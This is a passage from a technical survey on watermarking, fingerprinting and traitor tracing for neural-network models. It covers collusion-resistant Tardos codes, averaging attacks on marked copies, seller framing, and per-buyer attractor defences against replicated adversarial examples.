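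A judge could test a dated trigger set by training several models independently and running the triggers through them. If these models also appear stolen, the judge rejects the claim. This should expose triggers that work through transfer, but an accuser who files many claims could learn enough about the judge's models to design triggers that don't fool them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

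If the judge chooses the triggers, the accuser cannot present adversarial examples as triggers. But an owner who adds a watermark must then involve the judge before every release, even though few releases lead to a dispute. With a fingerprint, the judge can wait until somebody makes a claim. The method does not suit DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries.

A hash of all 100 images together could determine their labels in place of the judge, as Chain & Hash uses a hash to determine replies. An innocent model would then match about ten of the labels, even if the images are adversarial. The accuser could keep changing a pixel and trying again, and would need about 41 million attempts on average to reach 30 matches. A computer can easily make that many, so the judge would need a higher threshold, such as 48 matches, which would take about $2\times10^{21}$ attempts.

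The accused can also protect itself by training its model to resist adversarial examples, but the protection is only partial and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. In Liu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it reduced false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the ordinary threshold of 29% for Adi's scheme, and lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

Training records can also serve as evidence. In a proposal called proof-of-learning, the owner saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used at each stage so that a judge can repeat the training. Liu and colleagues object that this helps only if the suspect model is identical to the owner's, and that other researchers have forged such records with less work than real training takes.

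The "judge" in these papers is a role in a protocol, and a real court would have to decide how much weight to give the result. That weight would depend heavily on the false-match rate. At the 5% rate in Lukas and colleagues' comparison, a seller that checked 1,000 unrelated services would expect about 50 false matches. A match also shows at most that one model derives from another. Whether the derivation broke the law depends on the licence and on how the accused obtained the model.

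## A different mark for each recipient, and recipients who combine copies

All ten carmakers' copies carry the same ownership watermark, so even if a judge accepts it, it cannot show who posted the weights file. To trace the leak, the seller could add a different recipient mark to each copy. The seller could use Uchida's method with one secret matrix for all ten copies, train different bits into each, and keep a list of who received which bits. That is enough to catch a buyer who acts alone and leaves the bits intact, but two buyers who combine their copies can make the mark point to somebody else.

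### Two buyers average their weights

Suppose the seller numbers its buyers in binary, so that Buyer 3 gets 0011 and Buyer 5 gets 0101. Suppose also that every secret sum is +1 where the bit is 1 and −1 where it is 0. If the two buyers average their weights, they also average their secret sums, because each sum is linear in the weights:

| Copy | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
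| Buyer 3 (0011) | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Buyer 5 (0101) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average of the two | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The outer bits survive because the two copies agree there. The middle sums cancel, so small accidental differences between the copies determine their signs. The seller may therefore read 0001, 0011, 0101 or 0111. 0011 and 0101 each identify a colluder, but 0001 and 0111 identify Buyers 1 and 7, who are both innocent.

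Averaging the copies takes little effort, and if they have a common starting point and differ only in their marks, the result usually recognises signs as well as either copy. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González point out in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) that one attacker can do this alone by posing as several clients. Marks in sound recordings have the same weakness. In *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues averaged two copies of a recording and could not trace either user in 88% to nearly 100% of trials, depending on the system. The identifying number they recovered could belong to someone who had supplied neither copy.

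Longer random marks help at first. If each buyer has 1,000 random bits, a copy merged from two of them matches each colluder in about 750 positions and an innocent buyer in about 500. But suppose three colluders can choose which of their bits to keep, and always keep the one that only one of them has. All three agree in a quarter of the positions, where each of them matches the merged copy. In the other three-quarters, each colluder is the odd one out a third of the time. The expected share of matches is

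$$\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12,$$

the same as for an innocent buyer. Counting matches then gives the seller no evidence against any of them, however long the mark is.

### The marking assumption and the Boneh–Shaw code

Cryptographers studied this problem for films and software long before anyone marked a neural network. They usually start from the marking assumption, which is that colluders can alter only the positions where their copies differ. If Buyers 3 and 5 both have a 0 in the first position, they cannot find that position by comparing their copies. The assumption holds only approximately for a trained network, because fine-tuning or pruning can damage a bit that nobody has located.

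Dan Boneh and James Shaw published a code in 1998 that uses this assumption to trace colluders. A miniature version for four buyers looks like this:

| Buyer | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Real blocks are much longer, and the seller shuffles all the positions into the same secret order for every buyer. Only Buyer 1 has ones in block A, so a 1 there shows that Buyer 1 took part. Likewise, a 0 in block C shows that Buyer 4 took part.

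Only Buyer 2's bits differ between blocks A and B. Without Buyer 2's copy, colluders cannot tell block A's positions from block B's, so any ones they write should be spread about evenly over both. If block B contains many more ones than block A, Buyer 2 took part. The same comparison between blocks B and C tests Buyer 3. The colluders cannot pass every test, because if block A is all zeros and block C is all ones, the share of ones has to rise sharply somewhere in between.

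The blocks must be long enough to distinguish a real rise from chance, which makes the code long. With $c$ colluders among $c+1$ buyers, the length grows with $c^3$. In a version for more buyers, it grows with $c^4$ and with the logarithm of the number of buyers.

### Tardos's secret biases

Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code in 2003. According to the abstract of *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*, its length grows with $c^2$, and Boneh and Shaw's codes are about the square of that length. Tardos's codes still use random bits, but some positions are mostly ones across all buyers and others mostly zeros. The seller proceeds as follows:

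1. For each position, it draws a secret bias $p$ between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, where $\delta = 1/(300c)$. The probability density of $p$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which favours values near the two ends. For three colluders, about 38% of the biases lie below 0.1 or above 0.9.
2. It gives each buyer a 1 in that position with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, independently of the other buyers.
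3. It reads the bits of the suspect copy and gives every buyer a score at each position.
4. It adds up each buyer's scores and accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

If the buyer's bit is $x$ and the suspect copy's bit is $y$, the score is

$$U(x,y,p)=\frac{(2y-1)(x-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This is a later, symmetric version of the score; Tardos counted only the positions where the suspect copy has a 1. A match on a rare bit raises the score far more than a match on a common one. At $p=0.1$, where the suspect copy has a 1, a buyer who also has a 1 gains 3 points, and a buyer with a 0 loses a third of a point.

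In the next example, Buyers 3 and 7 have merged their copies and Buyer 5 is innocent. The merged copy reads 1, 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Bias $p$ | Merged copy | Buyer 3 | Buyer 7 | Buyer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 (+3.00) | 1 (+3.00) | 0 (−0.33) |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.33) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 (+0.50) | 0 (+0.50) | 0 (+0.50) |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−2.00) | 1 (+0.50) |
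| Total | | 3.33 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

All three buyers match the merged copy in four of five positions, but the colluders score higher because they share its rare 1. Five positions are far too few to support an accusation, but over thousands of positions the difference in scores becomes decisive.

An innocent buyer's score at each position has mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the colluders wrote there, so the total over $m$ positions has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt m$.

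The density of the biases makes the colluders' scores add up. Suppose $k$ of the $c$ colluders have a 1 at some position and they write a 1 in the merged copy. If we ignore the small cut-off $\delta$, these positions contribute on average

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\binom{c}{k}\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{c-k}\,\frac{k-cp}{p(1-p)}\,dp=\frac{1}{\pi}\binom{c}{k}\Big[p^k(1-p)^{c-k}\Big]_0^1$$

to the colluders' combined score. The bracket is 0 unless all the colluders have the same bit. Writing a 0 only reverses the sign, so where their bits differ, neither choice raises or lowers their expected combined score. Keeping the odd bit out no longer helps them.

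Where the colluders all have a 1, the marking assumption forces them to write a 1, which contributes $1/\pi$. Positions where they all have a 0 contribute another $1/\pi$. The coalition's combined score is therefore about $2m/\pi$, or $0.64m$, and the average colluder gets $0.64m/c$. This average must be large compared with the standard deviation of $\sqrt m$, so the length $m$ must grow with $c^2$.

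### From 12,600 bits to a few hundred

Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2008), in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, give Tardos's original length as

$$m=100\,c^2\left\lceil \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of accusing a given innocent buyer. For three colluders and a chance of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the mark needs $100\times 9\times 14 = 12{,}600$ bits.

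That leaves a wide margin. With 12,600 bits, the average colluder scores about 2,670 and an innocent buyer scores 0, give or take 112. Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Trace*, use a threshold that limits the risk of false accusation for any merged copy:

$$Z=\frac{BL}{3}+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{BL}{3}\Big)^2+2mL},\qquad L=\ln\frac1\varepsilon.$$

$B$ is the most that a single position can add to a score, about 30 here. The threshold is about 744, and the average colluder's score is more than three times that. The calculation assumes that the suspect copy depends on the innocent buyer's bits only through the biases, which is false if somebody has stolen the list.

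Škorić and colleagues say that several of Tardos's constants, including the 100, look arbitrary. His proof also makes a missed detection much less likely than a false accusation, although a seller would normally prefer the reverse. Škorić and colleagues report that the mark can be less than half as long if the seller can tolerate a high miss rate.

Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, compare later results. The table applies several of the known constants to the same case of three colluders and one chance in a million:

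| Result | Constant in place of 100 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original proof | 100 | 12,600 |
| A tighter proof for nearly the same code | 85 | about 10,600 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger's proof for finite coalitions | 23.79 | about 2,960 |
| Later analysis, large coalitions | 9.87 | about 1,230 |
| Nuida and colleagues' discrete biases, large coalitions | 5.35 | about 670 |
| Planning estimate in *ZK-Trace* | 4.93 | about 610 |
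| Theoretical minimum, large coalitions | 1.39 | about 170 |

The last four constants come from calculations for large coalitions, so they do not guarantee these lengths for three colluders. However, Nuida and colleagues also proved constants below 5 for some small coalitions.

The shorter length matters for networks. The largest layer that Uchida and colleagues tested had 2,304 averaged weights, and they advised using fewer bits than that, so a mark of about 600 bits would fit but one of 12,600 would not. Reading errors increase the length needed. If each bit flips with probability $q$, the planning estimate in *ZK-Trace* grows by a factor of $1/(1-2q)^2$, so a 15% error rate roughly doubles it.

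### DeepMarks and its 31 bits

*DeepMarks* (2018) applied a collusion code to networks before anyone used Tardos codes for them. It embeds the bits in the weights by Uchida's method but needs only 31 of them for 31 buyers. The code comes from a block design, a way of choosing groups of positions so that every pair of positions appears together in exactly one group. With $v$ positions and groups of $k$, there are

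$$n=\frac{v^2-v}{k^2-k}$$

groups, as *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* explains, and each buyer gets one. For $v=31$ and $k=6$, this gives $930/30 = 31$ buyers.

The tracing is easiest to follow if each buyer's mark has a 0 at the six positions in that buyer's group and a 1 everywhere else. The seller reads a 1 from a merged copy only where every colluder has a 1, so all six of each colluder's zeros show up. Any two groups share exactly one position, so each colluder can produce only one of an innocent buyer's six zeros, and five colluders can produce at most five. The seller accuses the buyers whose six zeros are all present. *DeepMarks* reports a detection rate of 100% for up to five colluders.

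Six colluders, or five colluders and one misread bit, can produce all of an innocent buyer's zeros. The code is short because it assumes that colluders combine their copies in a particular way and that every bit is read correctly, whereas Tardos codes work for any combination that respects the marking assumption. Karim and colleagues tested a DeepMarks-style code on models whose training had introduced reading errors. The code accused an innocent participant in 50% of coalitions overall and in 58% of those small enough for the design to handle.

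### Recipient marks in the weights and the answers

If the leaked model runs behind a rival's online service, the seller needs a recipient mark that shows in the model's answers. If each buyer has a separate trigger set, identifying the source of the leak takes many queries. With ten classes and random labels, six correct answers reduce the chance of a false match to one in a million. To find one buyer among 100, the seller would have to run six triggers for each, or 600 in all.

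Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's 2023 method uses the same triggers for every buyer but trains each buyer's copy to label them differently. Each trigger has ten secret probabilities, one for each class, instead of a single bias. The seller uses these probabilities to draw each buyer's label for that trigger. The score is the same as before, with $p$ now the probability of the label that the suspect model gave. Each answer raises or lowers each buyer's score. The seller stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which took 18 queries on average when one of 100 buyers leaked a copy. Clearing an unrelated model took 226 or 301 queries on average, depending on how the seller drew the probabilities.

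The researchers trained 100 copies of a small network on MNIST, with 1,000 noise images as triggers, and set the code up for at most six colluders. They then averaged copies and measured how often the merged copy broke the marking assumption by giving a label that none of the colluders had:

| Copies averaged | No further attack | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (not merged) | 0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
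| Two | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| Six | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

Extra queries made up for the violations. The seller found at least one colluder in every experiment, including tests of 2,500 six-member coalitions before and after further attacks. But all the copies had started training from the same random weights, and tracing from the answers failed when the starting weights differed. Real digits made worse triggers than noise because a merged copy tends to label them correctly.

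The same copies carry a second mark in 73,728 weights of one layer. Each buyer has a secret direction, perpendicular to everyone else's, and training turns a projection of the layer's weights towards it. If $c$ buyers average their copies equally, the result should have a component of $1/\sqrt c$ along each of their directions (0.71 for two colluders, 0.41 for six) and about 0 along the others. The seller can find one colluder from the model's answers, then identify the rest if a court orders access to the weights. The two marks together reduced accuracy from 97.64% to 97.46%.

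### A plain embedding fails at two copies

In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) then tried the method in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model on their own private data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, called the aggregator. The aggregator takes the seller's role and gives each organisation a marked copy.

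With 100 organisations, the plain method identified every leaker who acted alone and left the copy unaltered. When two organisations averaged their copies, it missed both in 497 of 500 trials. When six did so, it missed all six in all 500 trials. The labels were correct in each separate copy, so a test on single copies would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers suspected that too few neurons had learned the triggers. Each organisation trains a marked copy, so the changes it sends back also carry traces of its own mark into everyone else's copy. These changes disturb the neurons that the main task uses and may leave only a few weak neurons to store the triggers. The researchers therefore added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training (20% in this case) so that the network has to use more of them. With dropout, the aggregator found a colluder in every trial, using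 fewer than half of the 1,000 triggers. The mark in the weights worked with or without dropout. Even when six participants had averaged their copies and then pruned the result, the aggregator could use this mark to identify all six without accusing anyone else.

Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *BlackCATT* that dropout failed to protect the marks in larger networks. They tested two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A plain embedding identified single leakers about as well as their new method but failed once two copies were averaged. In a deep network, a merged copy's answers to the triggers often have little to do with those of the copies it came from.

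BlackCATT simulates the attack while it embeds the marks. For the copy with weights $\theta_j$, the aggregator picks five other copies at random and averages each with it in turn. It then adds this term to the loss:

$$L_j^{\mathrm{CA}}=\sum_{m}\min\big(\mathrm{CE}(W_j,\theta_{jm}),\;\mathrm{CE}(W_m,\theta_{jm})\big),\qquad \theta_{jm}=\tfrac12(\theta_j+\theta_m).$$

$W_j$ is the list of triggers with participant $j$'s labels, and CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the merged copy's answers are from those labels. Because of the minimum, the merged copy can give either participant's label, but a third label increases the loss. Training therefore pushes the networks towards satisfying the marking assumption. The aggregator also adjusts the trigger images in small gradient steps, as in a PGD attack, so that smaller differences between the copies are enough to produce the right labels.

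With 20 participants and 250 triggers, the aggregator missed no two-member coalitions on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 at the end of training. With five colluders, it missed none on CIFAR-100 but 54% on CIFAR-10. Pruning and fine-tuning the merged copy made tracing harder, but tracing was still likely to succeed with up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

A colluder in federated learning can also leak an earlier version of the model. On CIFAR-100, two participants who kept their copies from round 250 lost little accuracy (68.9% instead of 70.2%), but tracing with the final triggers missed them 72% of the time. Tracing with the triggers from round 250 missed them 8% of the time, so an aggregator should keep its old trigger sets. A seller who distributes only finished copies does not face this problem.

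The Tardos guarantee against false accusation assumes that the labels have no connection with the images, so the adjusted triggers also weaken the case for it. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues checked this by setting the allowed chance of a false accusation to 10% and counting how many occurred. The method accused the wrong participant in at most 4.2% of five-member coalitions and in none of the smaller ones. It also accused somebody in 8.4% of tests on 250 unrelated models. At their recommended setting of one in a million, they saw no false accusations, but they ran far too few trials to confirm such a low rate.

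They also changed how they drew the label probabilities. The 2023 study had favoured a setting that makes these probabilities nearly equal, but with BlackCATT that setting sometimes led to false accusations against particular participants, mainly when colluders had pruned and retrained a merged VGG16 copy.

A seller of finished copies can also make merged copies useless. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues mention DeepDIST, which transforms each copy so that a merged model performs badly. Reordering the neurons differently in each copy would probably have the same effect, since averaging would then combine neurons with different functions. But colluders who could match up the neurons first would undo it. Federated learning cannot use such methods because the participants' changes must fit together.

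### Tracing with a checked limit on false accusations

*ZK-Trace* concerns a network that recognises jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation signals. Ten monitoring stations train the network together, and a copy leaked by any of them would help an attacker learn which interference it misses. The researchers simulated the stations by dividing existing recordings among them, and repeated the tests on CIFAR-10.

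Each station's copy carries a secret Tardos codeword in one of two places. The weight version stores 512 bits in the scaling factors of the network's normalization layers and is meant for two colluders. The feature version stores 2,048 bits in the network's internal responses to fixed test inputs and is meant for three. The table shows how often the tracer named at least one colluder and no innocent station after averaging:

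| Version | Data | Two colluders | Three | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Satellite signals | 100% | 95% | 15% |
| Weights | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Features | Satellite signals | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Features | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from samples of coalitions. In a stricter test of the weight version, Karim and colleagues tried every copy on its own and every pair in 16 sets of ten. Before each accusation, a program calculated an upper limit on the chance that the bits would incriminate any innocent station. The tracer accused only if that limit was low enough to keep the risk within one in 1,000 per investigation, assuming that innocent stations' codewords are independent of the leaked copy. It identified all 160 single leakers and found a colluder in 712 of 720 pairs, without accusing an innocent station.

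These marks reduce accuracy more than those in the 2023 digit network. The weight version lowered accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and the feature version lowered it by 4.8 points on satellite signals and 6.1 on CIFAR-10. Distillation erased the weight version. The feature version survived in all 20 runs when the student copied the teacher's internal features, but in none of 20 when it copied only the answers, which are all a rival gets by querying a service.

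### A seller who frames a buyer

Collusion codes protect innocent buyers from other buyers but not from the seller. The seller of the sign classifier has all ten codewords and all ten copies. It could post Buyer 7's copy on the forum, or train Buyer 7's codeword into a new copy and post that. Buyer 7's score would be as high as if Buyer 7 had leaked the file, and the code's low false-accusation rate would make the evidence look stronger. A thief who broke into the seller's archive could do the same. This also gives a guilty buyer a defense, because the buyer can always claim that the seller leaked the copy.

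Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, *ZK-Trace*, cannot distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the station that received the same copy. A commitment registered in advance stops the tracer from changing a station's codeword later, but not from embedding the registered codeword in another copy. The scheme's cryptographic credential lets a station prove that it holds a secret without revealing it, but innocent and guilty stations can do this equally well. The scheme therefore assumes an honest tracer. Karim and colleagues suggest that proving who received a copy would take signed delivery receipts and an authenticated setup. A receipt would show that Buyer 7 had the copy, but it wouldn't rule out a leak by the seller, who would still have it too.

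Nasir Memon and Ping Wah Wong proposed a more thorough solution for digital images in 2001. In their buyer–seller protocol, the seller never sees the buyer's marked copy:

1. A trusted authority creates a random mark for the buyer, encrypts it with the buyer's public key and passes it to the seller.
2. The seller shuffles the encrypted mark in a secret order and adds it to the image, which it has encrypted with the same key. The encryption allows this without revealing the mark.
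3. The buyer decrypts the result and gets a marked image, but does not know the secret order and so cannot subtract the mark.
4. If the image leaks, the seller gives a judge the encrypted mark and the secret order. The judge obtains the decrypted mark from the buyer and looks for it in the leaked image.

The seller also adds a mark of its own beforehand so that it knows which buyer to name. The seller cannot frame that buyer because it never has the decrypted mark or the finished image. This protection depends on the authority being honest, since the authority and the seller could frame a buyer by working together.

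This is difficult to adapt to neural networks because the marks described here enter the network through training, which takes far more computation on encrypted weights than adding numbers to an encrypted image. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues mention federated schemes that embed watermarks under encryption, but BlackCATT needs a trusted aggregator that can read and average everyone's copies. A seller who never saw the finished copies could not train against collusion in this way, or run a doctored road sign through the ten copies to find the one the attacker used to make it.

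## Copies built so that an attack on one fails on another

Recipient marks leave a seller's copies almost identical in ordinary use, so a doctored stop sign that fools Buyer 7's copy will probably fool the other nine too. A seller can instead make the copies differ where attackers search for adversarial examples. The original aim was prevention: a sign that a malicious buyer perfected on its own car should fail on everyone else's. (Tracing, which came later, uses the same differences to find the copy that the attacker used.)

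### One weakness shared by every copy

Gmail illustrates the risk of using identical copies. It uses a small network called Magika to recognise the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner, and Google also published Magika as open-source software. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that the public copy and Gmail's copy had the same weights, so they could prepare an attack on their own computers and use it on Gmail. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file misled Magika in 90% of cases. Google has since deployed a defence that depends on keeping some details secret. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds 20% of the time.

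The example of the ten carmakers comes from the seller-buyer setting of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who first posted their remedy in 2021. It is meant to stop replication attacks by a malicious buyer who may know how the seller trains and varies the copies, but does not know the training images or the secret random seeds.

*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already proposed using an ensemble of locally generated models against adversarial examples. It criticised an earlier scheme that picks one model at random from three to six known ones, because an attacker could look for an example that fools them all.

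The obvious way to get different copies is to train each one separately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues wanted something cheaper that would also give the seller more control over the differences. Their method, parameter rewriting, starts from one trained model, the master copy:

1. The seller draws a secret seed $k_i$ for buyer $i$.
2. The seed generates a small function $A_{k_i}$, which takes an image $x$ and returns one number per class.
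3. The seller adds these numbers to the master copy's scores $M(x)$ and rescales the result:

$$M_i(x)=\frac{M(x)+A_{k_i}(x)}{\lVert M(x)+A_{k_i}(x)\rVert_1}$$

The function $A_{k_i}$ should have small values so that it rarely changes the answer for an ordinary photograph, but its slopes should be steep because attackers follow them to find adversarial examples.

### Attractors

The bumps and holes that such a function adds to the scores are called attractors. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) introduced them to protect a single model. An attractor is a point in the space of images that the surrounding gradients lead towards, so an attack that follows the gradient ends up there. The defender of that model could then recognise the adversarial example by its closeness to an attractor. A seller with many buyers needs a different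 set of attractors for each copy, but doesn't need this detection step.

Zhang, Chang and Lee took their attractors from image watermarking. An image watermark is a faint pattern added to an image, and a decoder measures how strongly the pattern is present. A good scheme can mark any image without visibly changing it, so every image has marked versions close by, and the decoder's output has peaks near every image an attacker might start from.

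The simpler of Zhang, Xu and colleagues' two decoders is called spread spectrum. For each buyer, the seed generates one random pattern $m_j$ per class, the same size as the image. The score added to class $j$ is $c_j = A\,(x\cdot m_j)$, where $x$ is the image and $A$ is a constant. Anyone who tries to raise the "speed limit" score on Buyer 3's copy will unknowingly add some of Buyer 3's "speed limit" pattern to the image.

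That pattern has almost no effect on Buyer 5's copy. The test images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two random patterns of that length is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$. Suppose the master copy scores "stop" 0.30 higher than "speed limit". The attacker finds a change that reduces this lead by 0.05 through the master copy and by 0.35 through Buyer 3's attractors. The lead is now −0.10, so Buyer 3's copy classifies the sign as a speed limit. On Buyer 5's copy, the same change reduces the lead by 0.05 through the master copy and by perhaps 0.006 through the attractors, so "stop" still leads by about 0.24.

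The spread spectrum score is linear in $x$, so its slope is the same everywhere and each class gets only one direction of pull. Quantization index modulation (QIM) gives far more bumps. Each class now has several patterns $m_{j,h}$. The decoder computes the projections $y_h = m_{j,h}\cdot x$ and measures how far they are from a regular grid with step $\delta$:

$$e'_j=\sum_h \alpha_h\,\Big|\,y_h+\tfrac{\delta}{2}-\delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\Big(\frac{y_h}{\delta}+\tfrac12\Big)\Big|$$

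The $\alpha_h$ are fixed weights. The decoder then converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for an image exactly on the grid. With a single pattern of weight 1 and $\delta=2$, the grid points are the odd numbers. A projection of 0.4 is 0.6 from the nearest grid point, which is 1, and scores 0.4. The score rises to 1 at a projection of 1, falls to 0 at 2 and returns to 1 at 3. This zigzag continues across the whole space of images. Halving $\delta$ makes the slopes twice as steep without raising the peaks, so the seller can mislead an attacker strongly while changing few ordinary answers.

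Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the gradients of two copies on the same image. With QIM, the cosine between them was close to 0 for almost all images, so two attacks that start from the same image begin in unrelated directions. With spread spectrum, the gradients stayed nearly parallel for a small share of the images, on which the attractors had little effect.

### Tying classes together

The permutation-based rewriter links each class's score to that of a partner class instead of adding bumps. It assigns the partners by using the seed to reorder the classes secretly. For example, it might link "stop" to "no entry" in Buyer 3's copy and to "give way" in Buyer 5's.

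Zhang, Xu and colleagues observed the effect when they ran the GeoDA attack on CIFAR-10 images. In an ordinary model, the attack sharply lowered the correct class's score and barely changed the others on average. In a rewritten copy, it lowered the scores of both the correct class and its partner, though the partner's fell slightly less. Part of the attacker's change to the image therefore acts on a pairing that exists only in that copy.

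Rewriting costs very little. The figures below are for VGG-19, a standard image network, on one graphics processor:

| | Separate training | QIM attractors | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training per copy | 3,800 seconds | none | none |
| Extra storage per copy | 78,366 KB | 2 KB | none |
| Extra time per image (normally 3.5 ms) | none | 0.4 ms | none |

Training a separate model for each of ten carmakers would take about ten and a half hours, which is practical, but for 1,000 buyers it would take 44 days. Methods that train several models jointly to make them differ more take even longer. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* that the paper on one such method, DVERGE, reported that 79% of attacks still transferred between five jointly trained models.

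### How often an attack replicated

The main test used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs with 43 classes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained ten models per data set, made ten rewritten copies of each, and attacked them with three hard-label attacks. Any wrong class counted as a success. The replication rate is the percentage of adversarial examples which, having fooled the attacker's copy, also fooled the victim's:

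| Copies | CIFAR-10: Boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | GTSRB: Boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Permutation | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Spread spectrum attractors | 40.1 | 47.7 | 39.1 | 28.4 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| QIM attractors | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| QIM and separate training | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

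In the headline result, for HopSkipJump on traffic signs, QIM attractors reduced replication to 0.5%, compared with 6.5% for separate training according to the paper's abstract, or 7.0% according to its results table. QIM also beat separate training in four of the table's other five columns. Spread spectrum did worse than separate training in all six columns, and permutation in five. The low-compute methods can supplement separate training, but only QIM could replace it.

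More than one copy of the model will encounter an adversarial sign on a public road. If each of the nine other copies fails independently with probability 0.5%, the chance that at least one misreads the sign is about 4%. If the probability is 7.0%, that chance rises to 48%. The copies' failures are probably correlated, which would lower both figures.

Even with the attractors, a buyer could still attack their own copy. HopSkipJump succeeded on 96.4% of traffic signs, compared with 99.0% for separately trained models. In the 2021 version of the work, QIM attractors lowered ordinary accuracy slightly, from 93.9% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.5% to 95.0% on GTSRB.

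Ding and colleagues are more pessimistic about separate training, arguing that models trained on the same data tend to converge and share most of their weaknesses, even if their random starting weights or the order of the data differ. The type of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. HopSkipJump and the boundary attack produce examples that lie just across the decision boundary of the attacker's copy, so a slightly different boundary is enough to defeat them. Ding and colleagues consider attackers who can read a model's weights and can push examples further past the boundary.

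The 2021 tests with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which does not look for the smallest change, support this reading. With a change of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, 60.9% of the examples replicated between separately trained traffic-sign models and 23.4% between copies with QIM attractors. With a change of 0.1, the rates were 87.0% and 91.5%, so the attractors no longer helped. An attacker who accepts a more visible change can therefore get round this defence. Stickers on a stop sign are a very visible change, but none of the tests involved physical signs.

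### Buyers who pool their copies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested collusion. Their attack averages the outputs of all the colluders' copies, searches for an adversarial example against that average, and keeps the example only if it fools every one of those copies. They gave the colluders white-box access to bound what they might achieve by reconstructing their copies from queries.

Apart from the rescaling, the average of $n$ copies is

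$$M(x)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{k_i}(x).$$

The master copy remains at full strength. The attractors pull in unrelated directions, so with $n$ colluding copies their combined pull shrinks to $1/\sqrt n$ of a single copy's, or about 35% with eight copies and 16% with forty. In the experiments, the attack's success on the victim's copy rose roughly linearly with the number of colluding copies.

*Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) splits each successful attack's effect on the correct class into the part due to the master copy, which every buyer shares, and the part due to the attractors. One part almost always dominated. It was usually the attractors' part, but when the image was already close to the decision boundary, the attack tended to work through the master copy. With eight colluders, the attractors' part became visibly smaller.

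They therefore replaced the fixed strength of the attractors with a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the image. It follows the gap between the master copy's highest and second-highest scores, which runs from 0 at the decision boundary to 1 for a completely confident answer:

- Where the gap is small, $\alpha$ is high, so that an attack meets attractors before it crosses the master copy's boundary. The seller chooses the largest value that costs 0.5% accuracy on training images with a gap below 0.2.
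- In the middle range, $\alpha$ is just above 0.
- Where the gap is large, $\alpha$ is slightly less than the gap divided by the difference between the attractor function's highest and lowest outputs. With a gap of 0.92 and attractor outputs from 0.1 to 0.9, this is just under 1.15. Even if the attractors favour the runner-up as much as possible, the original answer still wins.

$\alpha$ is a U-shaped function of the gap. It changes as the image changes, so an attack that proceeds in small steps also has to adjust to those changes.

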